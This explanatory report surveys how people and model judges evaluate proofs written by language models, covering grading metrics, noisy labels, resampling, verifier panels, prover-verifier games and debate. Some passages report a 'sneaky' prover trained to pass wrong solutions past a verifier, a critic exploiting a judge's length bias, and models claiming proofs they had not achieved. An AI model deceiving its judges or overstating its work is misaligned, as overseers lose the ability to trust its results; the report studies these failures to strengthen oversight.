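# How well people and machines judge mathematical proofs written by language models

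## What counts as a good proof and how a judge of proofs is measured

A mathematical proof is an argument that derives a statement from agreed assumptions by steps that a reader can check. Mathematicians call a proved statement a theorem. For example, the sum of two even numbers is always even, because 2a and 2b add up to 2(a + b), which is also twice a whole number. Trying a thousand pairs would make the claim plausible, but the algebra covers every pair. Longer proofs rely on lemmas, smaller statements that the author proves first, and if the proof of a lemma fails, the results that depend on it are left unproved. In October 2026 The Indian Express reported the withdrawal of three of the 722 mathematical manuscripts that OpenAI had generated with one of its models. A sign error in one of them had invalidated an argument and a construction that the other two used.

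Language models now write proofs for school competitions, university courses and open research questions, and they can write them faster than experts can read them. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (Nie, Ye and colleagues, 2026) starts from this shortage of expert readers. A person or a program has to decide which proofs to trust. Studies that test how well people and machines do this share a small set of concepts and measures.

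### A proof that fails at one step

Induction is a standard way to prove a statement for every whole number n from 1 upwards. The author proves it for n = 1, then proves that whenever it holds for n it also holds for n + 1. Together these carry the statement from 1 to 2, from 2 to 3, and so on without end. A well-known teaching example uses the method to "prove" that all horses have the same colour:

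1. In a group of one horse, all the horses have the same colour.
2. Suppose the statement holds for every group of n horses, and take a group of n + 1. Leave out the last horse, and the other n share a colour. Put it back and leave out the first horse instead, and again the remaining n share a colour.
3. These two groups of n overlap, so their colours must match, and all n + 1 horses have the same colour.

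In the proof that all horses are the same color, the inductive step fails only in going from one horse to two. Leaving out the last horse then leaves only the first, and leaving out the first leaves only the last, so the two groups don't overlap. The step depends on the lemma that they always do, which is false only in this case. A reader who checks the step on a typical group, such as five horses, will find it valid and accept the proof.

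A gap is a step that a proof needs but does not justify, whether or not the step is true. Nobody can fill the gap in the horse proof, but others could fill the one Euclid left in Proposition 35 of Book III, which concerns two lines that cross inside a circle. He proves it when both lines pass through the centre and when neither does, but omits the case where only one does. *Does the Proof Prove It That Way?* (2026) translates his proofs into a form that software can check, and supplies the missing case. It marks 17 gaps in Euclid's own reasoning across Book III, and concedes that what counts as a gap is subjective.

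Aberdein (2022), in *Deep Disagreement in Mathematics*, draws on the philosopher Don Fallis to sort gaps in proofs by their origin. An author may leave out steps to spare the reader, or may never have checked them, and neither is necessarily an error. An inferential gap, where the reasoning the author had in mind does not work, is always an error. All three can look identical in the written proof, for example as a line that begins with "clearly".

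That is a problem for anyone judging a language model's work. *Proof or Bluff?* (2025), an early test on the six problems of that year's USA Mathematical Olympiad, found that the models almost always claimed to have solved the problem, whereas human contestants typically know whether they have. One of the better models, o3-mini, often labelled a step "trivial" when the whole proof depended on it. The competition project *MathArena* (2025) gives its model judges a list of faults to look for, including unproved "obvious" steps, conclusions drawn from special cases, and missing edge cases like the one in the horse proof.

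### Correct, rigorous, useful

People ask judges of proofs whether a proof is correct, whether it is rigorous, and whether it is useful. A proof is correct if its steps establish the theorem as stated. It is rigorous if it justifies every needed step for its intended reader. It is useful if other people can take an idea, a method or an explanation from it.

Whether a proof counts as rigorous can depend on who reads it, even when the definition of rigour doesn't mention a reader. In Yacin Hamami's account, as described in *Argumentation in Mathematical Practice* (2023), a proof is rigorous if and only if one can routinely translate it into a formal proof, going from ordinary mathematical prose through ever finer inferences to the basic rules of a logical system. A translation that is routine for a specialist may be too hard for a second-year student. Gonzalez, Amiri Bavandpour and colleagues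 (2026) made this dependence on the reader explicit in *QEDBENCH*, which tested model judges on university-level proofs. They wrote one set of marking criteria in the style of an undergraduate course, with textbook definitions and step-by-step derivations, and another that lets an author skip whatever a specialist would find trivial. The choice of criteria can affect students' marks. In *When LLMs Help -- and Hurt -- Teaching Assistants in Proof-Based Courses* (2026), a model lowered students' grades for skipping steps that the course's conventions allowed them to skip.

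A judge who finds a gap must also decide how serious it is. Nie and colleagues' software classifies each suspected error as unreal, minor or substantial, and only a substantial error makes the proof fail. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026), which recruited mathematicians to referee AI systems' answers to unpublished research problems, uses a more practical test. A proof needs minor revisions if the referee is so confident that a mathematician in the field could repair the fault that nobody would need to review the repair. Otherwise it needs major revisions. The organisers also told referees not to place a comprehensible, correct proof below "minor revisions", however bad its exposition or citations, and asked for comments on novelty separately. This keeps the referee's judgement of correctness separate from their opinion of everything else.

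Rigour and usefulness can conflict. *Objectivity and Rigor in Classical Italian Algebraic Geometry* (2022) points out that a great deal of detail may make each step of an argument routine to check but the whole much harder to grasp.

Studies also use different thresholds for calling a proof correct. The judging instructions in *Not All Proofs Are Equal* (2026) count a proof as correct if it would earn at least 5 points out of 7. Gonzalez and colleagues require 0.9 out of 1, which allows only gaps in exposition. The two studies' pass rates therefore can't be compared without knowing both thresholds.

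### Why a right answer is not enough

A solution can reach the right answer through invalid reasoning, as when someone cancels the sixes in 16/64 to get 1/4. Many tests of mathematical ability nevertheless check only the final answer, because a program can do that easily. In *The Open Proof Corpus*, Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues (2025) had people judge the reasoning in language models' solutions to competition problems where the final answer was correct. OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had similar accuracy on final answers. Requiring a valid proof as well lowered Gemini's accuracy by 8% and o3's by almost 30%, and only 59.5% of o3's answers contained a correct proof.

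*Solving Inequality Proofs with Large Language Models* (2025) reports a much steeper fall. The model Grok 3 mini reached the right answer on 71.5% of problems, but its score fell to 6.0% when its steps were also checked. Other models did the checking, so some of the drop may be due to their strictness. All these models date from 2025 or earlier, so the sizes of the gaps are weak evidence about current systems. But a right answer can still rest on faulty reasoning, and many problems that ask for a proof have no final answer to check.

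### Four kinds of judge

The proofs so far are natural-language proofs, written in ordinary mathematical prose that a reader must understand in order to check. A formal proof is written in a programming language such as Lean, and a program called a proof checker tests every step against fixed rules. It would reject the horse proof at the overlap step, which cannot be proved for n = 1. *From Solvers to Research* (Jiang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) notes that such a check establishes that the exact formal statement follows from the declared axioms, but not whether the statement captures the theorem people had in mind, is new, or matters.

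Proof checkers are thus one kind of judge, and they accept only formal proofs. Natural-language proofs go to graders, referees or model judges.

Graders score proofs of problems whose solution is already known. They often work from a reference solution (a proof known to be correct) and a marking scheme that lists the steps and the points each one earns, commonly on the Olympiad scale of 0 to 7. Referees are experts in a field who judge a research proof as they would for a journal, usually with nothing to compare it to. Model judges are language models that receive a proof and return a score or a verdict. *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* (Ospanov, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tests model judges in two conditions, with a reference solution and marking scheme and with neither. The second condition is closer to refereeing research.

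### Measuring a judge on ten proofs

In this invented example, a judge scores ten proofs, and we assume for now that the reference scores are accurate. Both columns use a scale of 0 to 7, and a proof that scores 6 or more counts as correct.

| Proof | Reference score | Judge's score | Reference verdict | Judge's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7 | 7 | correct | accept |
| B | 7 | 6 | correct | accept |
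| C | 7 | 7 | correct | accept |
| D | 6 | 3 | correct | reject |
| E | 3 | 6 | wrong | accept |
| F | 2 | 7 | wrong | accept |
| G | 2 | 2 | wrong | reject |
| H | 1 | 2 | wrong | reject |
| I | 0 | 0 | wrong | reject |
| J | 0 | 1 | wrong | reject |

A false acceptance is a wrong proof that the judge passes. The judge passes E and F, two of the six wrong proofs, so the false acceptance rate is 2/6, or 33%. A false rejection is a correct proof that the judge fails. The judge fails D, one of the four correct proofs, so the false rejection rate is 1/4, or 25%.

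Precision is the share of accepted proofs that are correct. If a judge accepts five proofs and three of them are correct, its precision is 60%. Recall is the share of correct proofs that the judge accepts, which equals 100% minus the false rejection rate. If the same collection contains four correct proofs, the judge's recall is 3 out of 4, or 75%. Precision depends on the share of submitted proofs that are wrong as well as on the judge, so precision measured on one collection of proofs does not carry over to another.

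The judge's verdict matches the reference on seven of the ten proofs in the table, an accuracy of 70%. Nie and colleagues object to measuring judges by accuracy because valid proofs of hard problems are rare. A judge who rejected all ten proofs would score 60%, and if only one proof in a hundred were correct, rejecting every proof would score 99%.

Cohen's kappa corrects for this by subtracting the agreement that chance would produce. The judge accepts 50% of the proofs and the reference column counts 40% as correct. Two unconnected judges with those habits would both say yes on 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.20 of the proofs and both say no on 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.30, so they would agree half the time. Kappa divides the agreement above chance by the most there could have been:

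(0.70 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.40

Perfect agreement gives 1, and the judge who rejects everything gets 0.

Mean absolute error applies to scores instead of verdicts. It is the average distance between the judge's score and the reference. The ten distances add up to 14, so the error is 1.4 points. The judge's scores are also 0.6 points too high on average, which studies report as bias. Scores can also be compared using a weighted kappa, which penalises each disagreement by the square of its distance. On these ten proofs the weighted kappa is 0.70, while the unweighted kappa on the verdicts is 0.40, so a kappa is hard to interpret without knowing which kind it is.

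### The missing true label

The arithmetic above depends on the reference column being correct. In most studies of natural-language proofs, other experts filled in that column, and they make mistakes too.

Dekoninck and colleagues had two people judge about a tenth of their corpus of 5,062 proofs, and the pairs agreed on 90.4% of those. If each person errs with probability p, independently of the other, they agree when both are right or both are wrong:

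0.904 = (1 − p)² + p²

This gives p of about 5%. Even a flawless judge would appear only about 95% accurate against labels with that error rate. The assumption of independence is optimistic, though, because most of the disagreements arose because one person had overlooked an error, and both people can miss a subtle one. When they do, their agreement counts as evidence of reliability. The study also uses the 90.4% as the human baseline for model judges, although that figure measures how often people agree rather than how often they are right.

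One way around this problem is to plant errors in correct solutions. Ospanov and colleagues did this with mistakes meant to lower the score by a chosen number of points. Two experts still gave the same score to only 58% of the 48 resulting solutions, with a mean absolute difference of 0.62 points and a weighted kappa of 0.76. The paper calls the set a "reliable gold standard", but it is only a fair standard for spotting large differences and a weak one for deciding whether a judge who is half a point away has made a mistake.

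Other studies resolve disagreements between human graders. Gonzalez and colleagues bring in a third expert, while in *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (2025) the experts discuss their differences. Those experts could also consult a model's judgement while grading, so their labels are not wholly independent of the kind of judge they are later used to measure. Discussion produces a single score for each proof, but it cannot recover an error that none of the experts noticed.

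A stricter policy is to keep only the undisputed cases. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) builds a test from the 39 solutions that the First Proof referees had judged. It excludes one error-ridden system, then keeps only proofs that every referee rated essentially flawless or every referee rated in need of major revisions. This leaves 16 proofs, 13 flawed and 3 correct. The labels are more reliable, but the test excludes borderline proofs, and with only three correct proofs, each false rejection changes the false-rejection rate by 33 percentage points.

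Formal proofs reduce the difficulty but do not remove it. For *FormalTCS* (2026), a benchmark in theoretical computer science, experts cross-checked each other's annotations and agreed on 93% of the formal proofs, against 90% of the natural-language claims. Some disagreements among experts may even resist rational resolution, and Aberdein offers the controversy over Shinichi Mochizuki's work on the abc conjecture, a problem in number theory, as a possible case.

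High agreement between a model and an expert is therefore hard to interpret. In *GTBench* (2026), two experts and a model judged proofs in graph theory. On proofs from models prompted to reason step by step, each expert agreed more with the model judge (kappas of 0.64 and 0.55) than with the other expert (0.52). On proofs written without that prompting, the experts agreed more with each other (0.57) than with the model judge (0.48 and 0.50). Neither result shows who was right about any proof.

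When a judge reports an error that the experts did not list, a score based on agreement counts it as a false alarm even if the error is real. *PaperJury* (2026), which concerns the review of research papers more broadly, sends such extra findings to experts who do not know where they came from. It credits the findings they uphold in a separate precision figure that is not part of the main score.

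## What a fallible judge can and cannot guarantee

Knowing a judge's error rates exactly is not enough to determine how far to trust a proof that the judge accepts. That also depends on what fraction of the submitted proofs are correct and how many attempts came before the accepted one.

### When correct proofs are rare

Suppose a judge accepts 95% of correct proofs and 15% of wrong ones. If 20 of 100 submitted proofs are correct, the judge accepts 19 of those and 12 of the 80 wrong ones, so 61% of the 31 accepted proofs are correct.

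On a hard open problem, perhaps one attempt in a hundred is correct. Out of 10,000 such attempts, the same judge passes 95 of the 100 correct proofs and 1,485 of the 9,900 wrong ones, so only 6% of the proofs it accepts are correct, even though its error rates have not changed. If it accepted all 100 correct proofs, the figure would still be 6%. For half the accepted proofs to be correct, the judge would have to pass fewer than 1% of the wrong ones.

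Nie and colleagues express the same problem as a workload for experts. Let p be the share of submitted proofs that are correct, a the judge's recall, and b its false acceptance rate. For each correct proof they find, the experts must read on average

1 + (1 − p)b / (pa)

accepted proofs. This comes to 1.6 when 20% of the proofs are correct and 16.6 when 1% are. Real judges can be much worse than the invented one. On solutions to the First Proof research problems, Nie and colleagues' untrained method with the model gpt-oss-120b still let through 42% of wrong proofs, at a setting that rejected at most 5% of correct ones. If 1% of submissions were correct, an expert would have to read about 45 accepted proofs to find one. They deliberately used weak models, to imitate problems beyond a model's ability. On the other hand, they chose the setting on the same proofs they tested, which flatters the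 result.

### Trying again until the judge accepts

A language model can write another proof whenever the judge rejects one, and keep going until one passes. Assume that the attempts are independent. Each attempt ends the search with a correct proof with probability pa, and with a wrong one with probability (1 − p)b. Call the sum of these s. The chance that the search ends at attempt k with a correct proof is then (1 − s)^(k−1) × pa, and adding this up over all k gives

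P(correct, given accepted) = pa / (pa + (1 − p)b)

This is the precision of a single round of judging (61% or 6% in the examples above), and it doesn't depend on the number of attempts. More attempts make it more likely that some proof passes, but not that a passing proof is correct. When 1% of attempts are correct, a single attempt has a 15% chance of producing an accepted wrong proof. Within ten attempts that chance reaches 77%, while the chance of an accepted correct proof reaches only 5%. The search then mostly finds wrong proofs whose flaws this judge misses.

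Asking the same judge again helps if its mistakes are passing lapses, but not if the same flaw fools it every time. Nie and colleagues found that extra votes from one model improved the filtering of wrong proofs only up to a plateau.

When a system works on a mix of easy and hard problems, proofs accepted on later attempts are less likely to be correct. Suppose it uses the judge from the examples on 50 easy problems, where half its attempts are correct, and 50 hard ones, where 1% are. Of the proofs accepted on the first attempt, 68% are correct. By the fifth attempt, nearly all the easy problems already have an accepted proof, and only 24% of the newly accepted proofs are correct.

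*The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) found this pattern in computer programs. The judge was a small set of tests, and programs counted as correct if they also passed a much larger hidden set. False acceptances became more common with more attempts because the remaining tasks were the hard ones. Weaker models also wrote more programs that passed the small set but failed the large one, so some of these models could not match a single attempt by the stronger GPT-4o, however many times they tried. The models are old and the tasks were not proofs, but the formula applies to any judge with a fixed rate of false acceptance.

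Stroebl and colleagues also accounted for the harm of accepting wrong programs. When that harm was four times the benefit of accepting a correct one, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models they tested, even if computing was free. In the proof example, when 20% of the proofs are correct, the judge accepts 19 correct proofs and 12 wrong ones. Relying on the judge therefore does more harm than good if the harm of accepting a wrong proof is more than about 1.6 times the benefit of accepting a correct one.

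If b is zero, the formula gives 100% for any number of attempts. This is why Stroebl and colleagues exempt proof checkers from the limit, at least for the exact formal statement. For natural-language proofs, precision rises only if the prover gets better or the judge accepts fewer flawed proofs. Waiting for new information may improve the verdict, as in hindsight feedback, where people rate an output after seeing a real or simulated outcome.

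### Adding more judges

Asking several judges can also lower the false acceptance rate. Three independent judges like the one above would all accept a wrong proof with probability 0.15³, or 0.3%, and a correct one with probability 0.95³, or 86%. If two votes are enough, the panel accepts 6% of wrong proofs and 99% of correct ones.

These figures assume that the judges err independently. Suppose instead that 10 of every 100 wrong proofs contain a flaw that all three judges miss, and that each judge independently passes 5 of the other 90. Each judge still accepts 15% of wrong proofs, but a panel that requires all three to accept now passes about 10% of them instead of 0.3%.

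| Who must accept | Wrong proofs accepted | Correct proofs accepted | Accepted proofs that are correct, if 20% of submissions are | The same, if 1% of submissions are |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One judge | 15% | 95% | 61% | 6% |
| Two of three independent judges | 6% | 99% | 80% | 14% |
| All three independent judges | 0.3% | 86% | 98% | 72% |
| All three judges, with a shared blind spot | 10% | 86% | 68% | 8% |

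If the three judges made exactly the same mistakes, the panel would be equivalent to one judge. When judges' errors are only partly correlated, a common formula gives the equivalent number of independent votes as n / (1 + (n − 1)r), where n is the number of judges and r is the average correlation between their errors.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families on whether one sentence follows from another. The average correlation between their errors was 0.39, which made the nine judges equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes. Adding more similar judges could not raise that number above 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas equally accurate independent judges would have been right 99.99% of the time. The reference answer was the majority view of 100 people, and Kohli deliberately included sentences on which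 people disagree, so some of the shared "errors" may be defensible readings.

Stronger models do not necessarily make more independent mistakes. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 which of two responses was better. The models were right 92% of the time on average, but their errors correlated at 0.56, and all three erred together 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent. By the formula, they counted as 1.4 independent votes. A mixed panel of eleven frontier and weaker models counted as 3.8, yet its majority was right slightly less often (91.5% against 93.3%), because independence cannot make up for poor judgement. Neither study used proofs, so these correlations may not hold for proof grading.

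Panels of people may have the same problem. *Computational Complexity Theory*, a research agenda from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), warns that human judges' biases are highly correlated across judges and over time. For example, two referees from the same field may both mistake a false lemma for a standard result.

### Training a prover against a verifier

Resampling only selects among the proofs that a model already writes, but training on a judge's verdicts makes the model write more of what the judge accepts, including proofs with flaws that the judge tends to miss. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (Lechner, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) shows that even a small number of wrong judgements can cause a large error in what a model learns.

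A prover-verifier game tries to improve the judge at the same time as the model. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, played it with grade-school mathematics problems whose answers were known:

1. They trained a small model, the verifier, to score correct solutions above wrong ones.
2. They trained a larger model, the prover, in two roles. In the helpful role it earned rewards for correct solutions that scored highly with the verifier. In the sneaky role it earned them for wrong solutions that scored highly.
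3. They added the new solutions to the training data, trained a fresh verifier on them, and began another round.

The game aims for completeness and soundness. Completeness means that the helpful prover's solutions are correct and the verifier accepts them. Soundness means that the verifier rejects every wrong solution a comparable prover can produce. Kirchner and colleagues prove that an ideal equilibrium of the game has both properties, but the proof assumes a prover that could learn any strategy. In practice, they could test the verifier only against the attacks they thought of.

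They also tested whether people could check the solutions, giving paid contractors 45 seconds for each. When the researchers trained a model only to reach correct answers, its solutions grew longer and eventually largely unintelligible, and the contractors became slower and less accurate. When they trained with the game, the contractors' accuracy on the helpful prover's solutions rose over the rounds until it matched their accuracy on solutions from before training. The contractors caught fewer of the sneaky prover's errors as training went on, although that result comes from a pilot study with possible design flaws.

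This is encouraging evidence that solutions a small model can check are also easier for people to check. But checking school arithmetic for 45 seconds is very different from refereeing a research paper. The method also reduced accuracy, an effect known as the legibility tax. The prover solved about 60% of the problems, compared with 80% for the model trained only to get right answers.

Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, avoid the legibility tax by using two models. A solver learns to get the answer right, and a translator then learns to rewrite the solution in a form that a verifier can check, without changing the answer. On 1,024 school problems, the translated solutions were right 56.9% of the time, against 57.0% for the solver alone and 22.3% for a version of the older game. Kim and Lee caution that the older method may have scored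 lower partly because its prover had no room to reason before writing. They used small, old models and did not test the solutions on people, so it is unknown whether people would find the translations easier to check.

### Debate about a disputed step

A reader who cannot check a whole proof can check parts of it. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, analyse a procedure in which a person questions a model about its argument, accepts the claim after enough checks pass, and rejects it at the first failure. This procedure can limit the chance of accepting a false claim, whatever the model answers, provided someone knows how often each check could miss an error. That rate seems hard to establish for a natural-language proof.

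Checking more steps of a proof makes a reader more likely to find an error, but also more likely to reject a correct proof. If one step of a 200-step proof is false, checking 20 steps at random finds it only 10% of the time. A reader who checks all 200 steps and wrongly faults 1% of sound ones would reject a correct proof of that length 87% of the time.

Debate tries to avoid this problem by having an opponent choose the step to check. One model defends the proof and splits it into smaller claims. A second model picks the claim it considers false, the first splits that claim again, and they continue until the dispute is small enough for the judge to settle. If each round halves the disputed part, eight rounds are enough to narrow a 200-step proof to a single step. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) explains that in a related version with cross-examination, the judge rules only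 on the disputed claim and so can oversee computations too large to carry out in full.

However, the second model must be able to find the false claim. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) discusses a case where it cannot. The first model argues that a large number is prime and splits this into claims that the number has no factor in one range, none in the next, and so on. A quick test can show that the number is not prime, but the second model would have to find a factor to identify the false claim, and finding one may be infeasible. In that case the second model cannot win, even though the test shows that the argument is wrong.

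In the proposed remedy, the second model only has to estimate how likely each claim is to be true, and the first must show where an estimate is wrong. If neither model can locate the false claim, the first gains nothing by hiding it. The guarantee requires a stable argument, one that rests on several independent pieces of evidence. Proofs seem a poor fit, because one false lemma can invalidate the whole proof. AISI considers every current debate protocol insufficient in some way, and lists systematic human error among the unsolved problems.

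Experiments with people are promising but concern subjects other than mathematics. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) reports five experiments in which 507 participants answered questions about scientific and technological discoveries. Debate improved their judgements, but consultancy, in which a single expert argues for one answer, did not (accuracy was 51.25% before and 48.75% after). Weaker models acting as judges had mixed results. According to *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), earlier studies found large advantages for debate where the debaters could quote a text the judge had not seen, and smaller ones in mathematics and coding.

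*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) trained a model on mathematics through debate, with a weaker model as judge. Debate made the trained model less prone to exploit the judge's weaknesses, but only when the critic was restricted. In preliminary runs without those restrictions, the critic won by writing at length, because the judge favoured long answers. The study scored only final answers, so it doesn't show whether the reasoning was valid or whether a person could have checked it.

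Nie and colleagues provide more direct evidence on proofs. They separated finding possible errors from checking each one, and measured how often a model judge rated a faulty case as more suspect than a sound one. Guessing would score 0.5. On solutions to First Proof problems, the same model scored 0.68 when judging whole solutions and 0.90 when judging single alleged errors. This supports the idea that a judge does better with a specific objection to examine, although these objections came from a model looking for errors rather than a debater trying to win.

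## How reliably human experts grade model-written proofs

Researchers in mathematics education studied how experts judge proofs long before language models could write them. Their work suggests that experts disagree because one grader may overlook an error that another sees, or because both may see the same gap but differ on whether it matters.

### How mathematicians check a proof

Weber (2008), in *How do mathematicians determine if an argument is a valid proof?*, asked eight mathematicians, none of whom did research in number theory, to think aloud while they judged arguments in that field. The first four were short proofs of the same elementary statement, and Weber presented them as students' work. The other four were harder, and he presented them as possible submissions to an expository journal.

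Seven of the eight mathematicians began with the structure, identifying the method of proof and its assumptions, and went through the individual lines only if these made sense. One rejected a proof when they reached the line that assumed its conclusion.

Participants were selective in their line-by-line checking. They read an assertion that could reasonably be right or wrong on 225 occasions, and on 122 of these they accepted it at once without comment. They rejected 20 assertions and could not decide on 6. In the other 77 cases they hesitated and then found a reason to accept the step. They worked out a small proof in 15 cases, argued informally in 33 and relied on examples in 19. One proof claimed that 3^a + 1 leaves a remainder of 2 on division by 8 whenever a is even. A mathematician tried a = 2, got 10, and moved on. The claim is true, but a check like this can miss a step that fails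 only in a special case, like the overlap step in the horse proof.

Those who felt able to judge agreed on nearly all the arguments. The main exception was a five-line proof that if 3 divides n², then 3 divides n. The proof goes directly from n × n = 3x to the conclusion that 3 divides n. That step needs the theorem that a prime number that divides a product must divide one of its factors. All eight mathematicians saw that the theorem would fill the gap, but they did not know whether the student's course had covered it. Five rejected the proof, each with some reservation.

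The graders' time and expertise also affected their verdicts. Four of the eight graders could not decide whether one step was correct in a valid proof from a mathematical journal. Three declined to give a verdict, and the fourth called the proof probably valid. Requiring every grader to choose between "correct" and "incorrect" would hide this uncertainty.

### When experts apply different standards

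In *On mathematicians' different standards when evaluating elementary proofs*, Inglis, Mejia-Ramos and colleagues (2013) asked 109 research-active mathematicians whether a short calculus proof was valid, and found substantial disagreement. Applied mathematicians were more likely than pure mathematicians to accept the proof. Mathematicians who rejected it were more confident than those who accepted it.

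The researchers also showed participants who had accepted the argument a reason that other mathematicians had given for rejecting it. Most still accepted it. If they had just overlooked the fault, many should have changed their minds, so they seem to have thought it tolerable. Inglis and colleagues conclude that mathematicians do not share a single standard of validity.

One argument cannot show how often such splits occur, but a later survey suggests they are uncommon for ordinary proofs. Weber and Czocher (2019), in *On mathematicians' disagreements on what constitutes a proof*, asked 94 mathematicians to judge five arguments. The mathematicians disagreed about a visual argument and a computer-assisted one, which they regarded as atypical, but there was a strong consensus that the typical proofs were valid. Agreement between graders therefore depends partly on how many of the proofs they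 grade are borderline.

How reliably experts grade proofs also depends on what they have to decide. Inglis and Aberdein found widespread disagreement about one proof's precision, intricacy, utility and beauty in *Diversity in Proof Appraisal*. A verdict of "correct" or "incorrect" hides much of this variation, so it is easier to agree on but less informative.

### The Open Proof Corpus

Dekoninck and colleagues reduced disagreement about standards by setting detailed rules for their 13 judges. Each judge had competed in the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) or reached the final stages of selection for it. In four weeks they graded 5,062 proofs of 1,010 problems, about 84% of them at high-school level. Counting second readings, each judge gave an average of about 430 verdicts, or 15 a day.

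The judges saw the problem, the official solution if there was one, and the proof, but not the name of the model that wrote it. They marked the proof correct or incorrect, justified the verdict in writing, and could comment on individual sentences. They could also abstain or mark a verdict as uncertain.

A proof counted as correct if it would earn at least 5 points out of 7. It could lose a point for an arithmetical slip that was easy to fix, an omitted special case that was easy to prove, or a skipped step that needed little work. The judges had to reject a proof that did any of the following:

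- called a step trivial when it was not immediately obvious
- left out long algebraic calculations, even if it described the method
- generalised from a pattern without proving that the pattern holds
- cited a theorem that a quick online search could not find

The models had instructions not to skip steps. If a model called a step trivial anyway, the judge had to assume the model could not prove it. This rule settles the question that divided Weber's mathematicians, who had to guess what the student was entitled to assume.

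The researchers first tried the rules on about 300 proofs. Four experienced judges graded these, and around 35% of the proofs received a second verdict. The researchers then clarified the instructions. Over the whole project, pairs of judges agreed 90.4% of the time. This corresponds to a Cohen's kappa of about 0.80 if 43% of the proofs with two verdicts were correct, the same share as in the corpus.

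In most of the remaining disagreements, one judge had missed an error, which clearer rules could not have prevented. The judges rarely knew when they were at risk of missing one. They flagged fewer than 3% of proofs as uncertain but disagreed on 9.6% of the proofs that two of them graded. Even if they had disagreed on every flagged proof, more than two-thirds of the disagreements would have been over proofs that nobody had flagged. Sending only the flagged proofs to a second grader would therefore miss most of the mistakes that a second grader can find.

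### Could the bias test detect a shared mistake?

After the judges had graded several hundred proofs, the researchers began using o4-mini, an OpenAI model, to write them a short summary of each proof. The summary listed up to four possible faults but gave no verdict. The judges reported that the summaries helped them find errors faster and more accurately.

The model's summaries could also make the judges adopt its opinions. To test this, Dekoninck and colleagues asked o4-mini to judge proofs and measured how often its verdicts matched the human ones. The rate of agreement did not change significantly once the judges had summaries. The researchers concluded that the summaries had introduced no bias, but they gave no figures for the comparison.

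This test could detect a large shift towards o4-mini's verdicts, but probably not a small one. If the researchers compared 400 earlier proofs with 4,000 later ones, and o4-mini matched the judges about 84% of the time, as it did in a separate test, chance alone could move the difference between the two agreement rates by almost 4 percentage points in either direction.

A small shift in agreement with o4-mini can still matter. In an invented example, 50 of every 1,000 proofs contain a flaw that o4-mini misses. Judges miss 10 of these flaws without summaries and 20 with them, because they focus on the listed faults instead. The number of missed flaws doubles, but the judges' agreement with o4-mini rises by only one percentage point. The test cannot reveal flaws that a judge and o4-mini would both have missed anyway, because they agree with or without summaries.

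Other changes make the comparison harder to interpret. The researchers added more problems from international competitions when the models did well on national ones, and DeepSeek's R1 replaced Grok 3 mini partway through. Either change could have raised or lowered agreement with o4-mini and so masked an effect of the summaries. The summaries might also have helped judges find real errors that o4-mini missed in its own verdicts, which would have lowered agreement and could have offset a harmful influence.

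Two judges who read the same summary may overlook the same flaw, so their true error rate could be higher than the 5% estimated from their agreement. The researchers recognised this risk and withheld the summaries in experiments where o4-mini chose the best of several proofs, so that its opinion could not influence both the choice and the grade. A better test would randomly assign the same proofs to judges with and without summaries, and include planted errors that the summaries do not mention.

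### Human and model judges on the same proofs

Dekoninck and colleagues describe language models as human-level judges. On 292 proofs from the corpus, GPT-5's verdict matched the human label 89.3% of the time, or 90.8% when it judged each proof five times and the majority verdict was used. The figure for humans was 90.4%.

These percentages are roughly comparable because each compares a new verdict with a human one. If 5% of the human labels are wrong and GPT-5's errors are independent of the human errors, GPT-5 was right about 94% of the time with one attempt and 95% with five, about as often as an individual human judge.

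The comparison has weaknesses, though. The human figure comes from different proofs, and the margins of error are about 3 percentage points on each side. Some judges had read o4-mini's list of faults before they set the labels, which could favour models that notice the same faults. Only 36% of the test proofs were correct, so a judge who rejected every proof would have scored 64%, more than GPT-4.1's 61.4%.

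The result also depends on the level of the problems. On 560 solutions to problems from the Putnam, a competition for undergraduates, GPT-5 matched the human labels 83.6% of the time. Gemini 2.5 Pro matched them 70.9% of the time, down from 85.4% on the main test. The human agreement figure covers school and university problems together, so it is unclear how much of Gemini's drop came from weaker model judgements and how much from less reliable labels.

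### Olympiad proofs since early 2025

*Proof or Bluff?*, an earlier study by several of the same researchers, tested models on the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad. It found that the models' proofs had serious flaws and that model judges were poor at grading them. The study covered only six problems, and the judges had to score each proof on a points scale, which is harder than choosing between correct and incorrect.

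Its results are now mainly of historical interest. Dekoninck and colleagues report that another study from early 2025, by Mahdavi and colleagues, found that no model exceeded 5% on problems from the IMO Shortlist, from which the Olympiad's organisers choose their questions. In the Open Proof Corpus, o4-mini proved almost 20% of the Shortlist problems, and Gemini 2.5 Pro proved almost 83% of a set of Putnam problems. The studies used different graders and rules, so better models may not explain the whole increase. By October 2026 OpenAI was generating hundreds of research manuscripts, and mistakes in such work are much harder to check against a known solution.

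### Three evaluators and eleven graduate problems

*GTBench* tested graders on harder problems than those in school competitions. Five models each answered 11 graduate-level proof problems in graph theory, the study of networks of points and connecting lines. They answered each problem twice, once when asked directly and once when told to reason step by step. Three people with extensive experience grading graduate mathematics compared all 110 answers with reference solutions, without knowing which model had written each answer.

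Each evaluator gave a score of 0, 0.5 or 1, then converted their own scores into a verdict of correct or incorrect. Two evaluators who both gave an answer 0.5 could therefore reach opposite verdicts.

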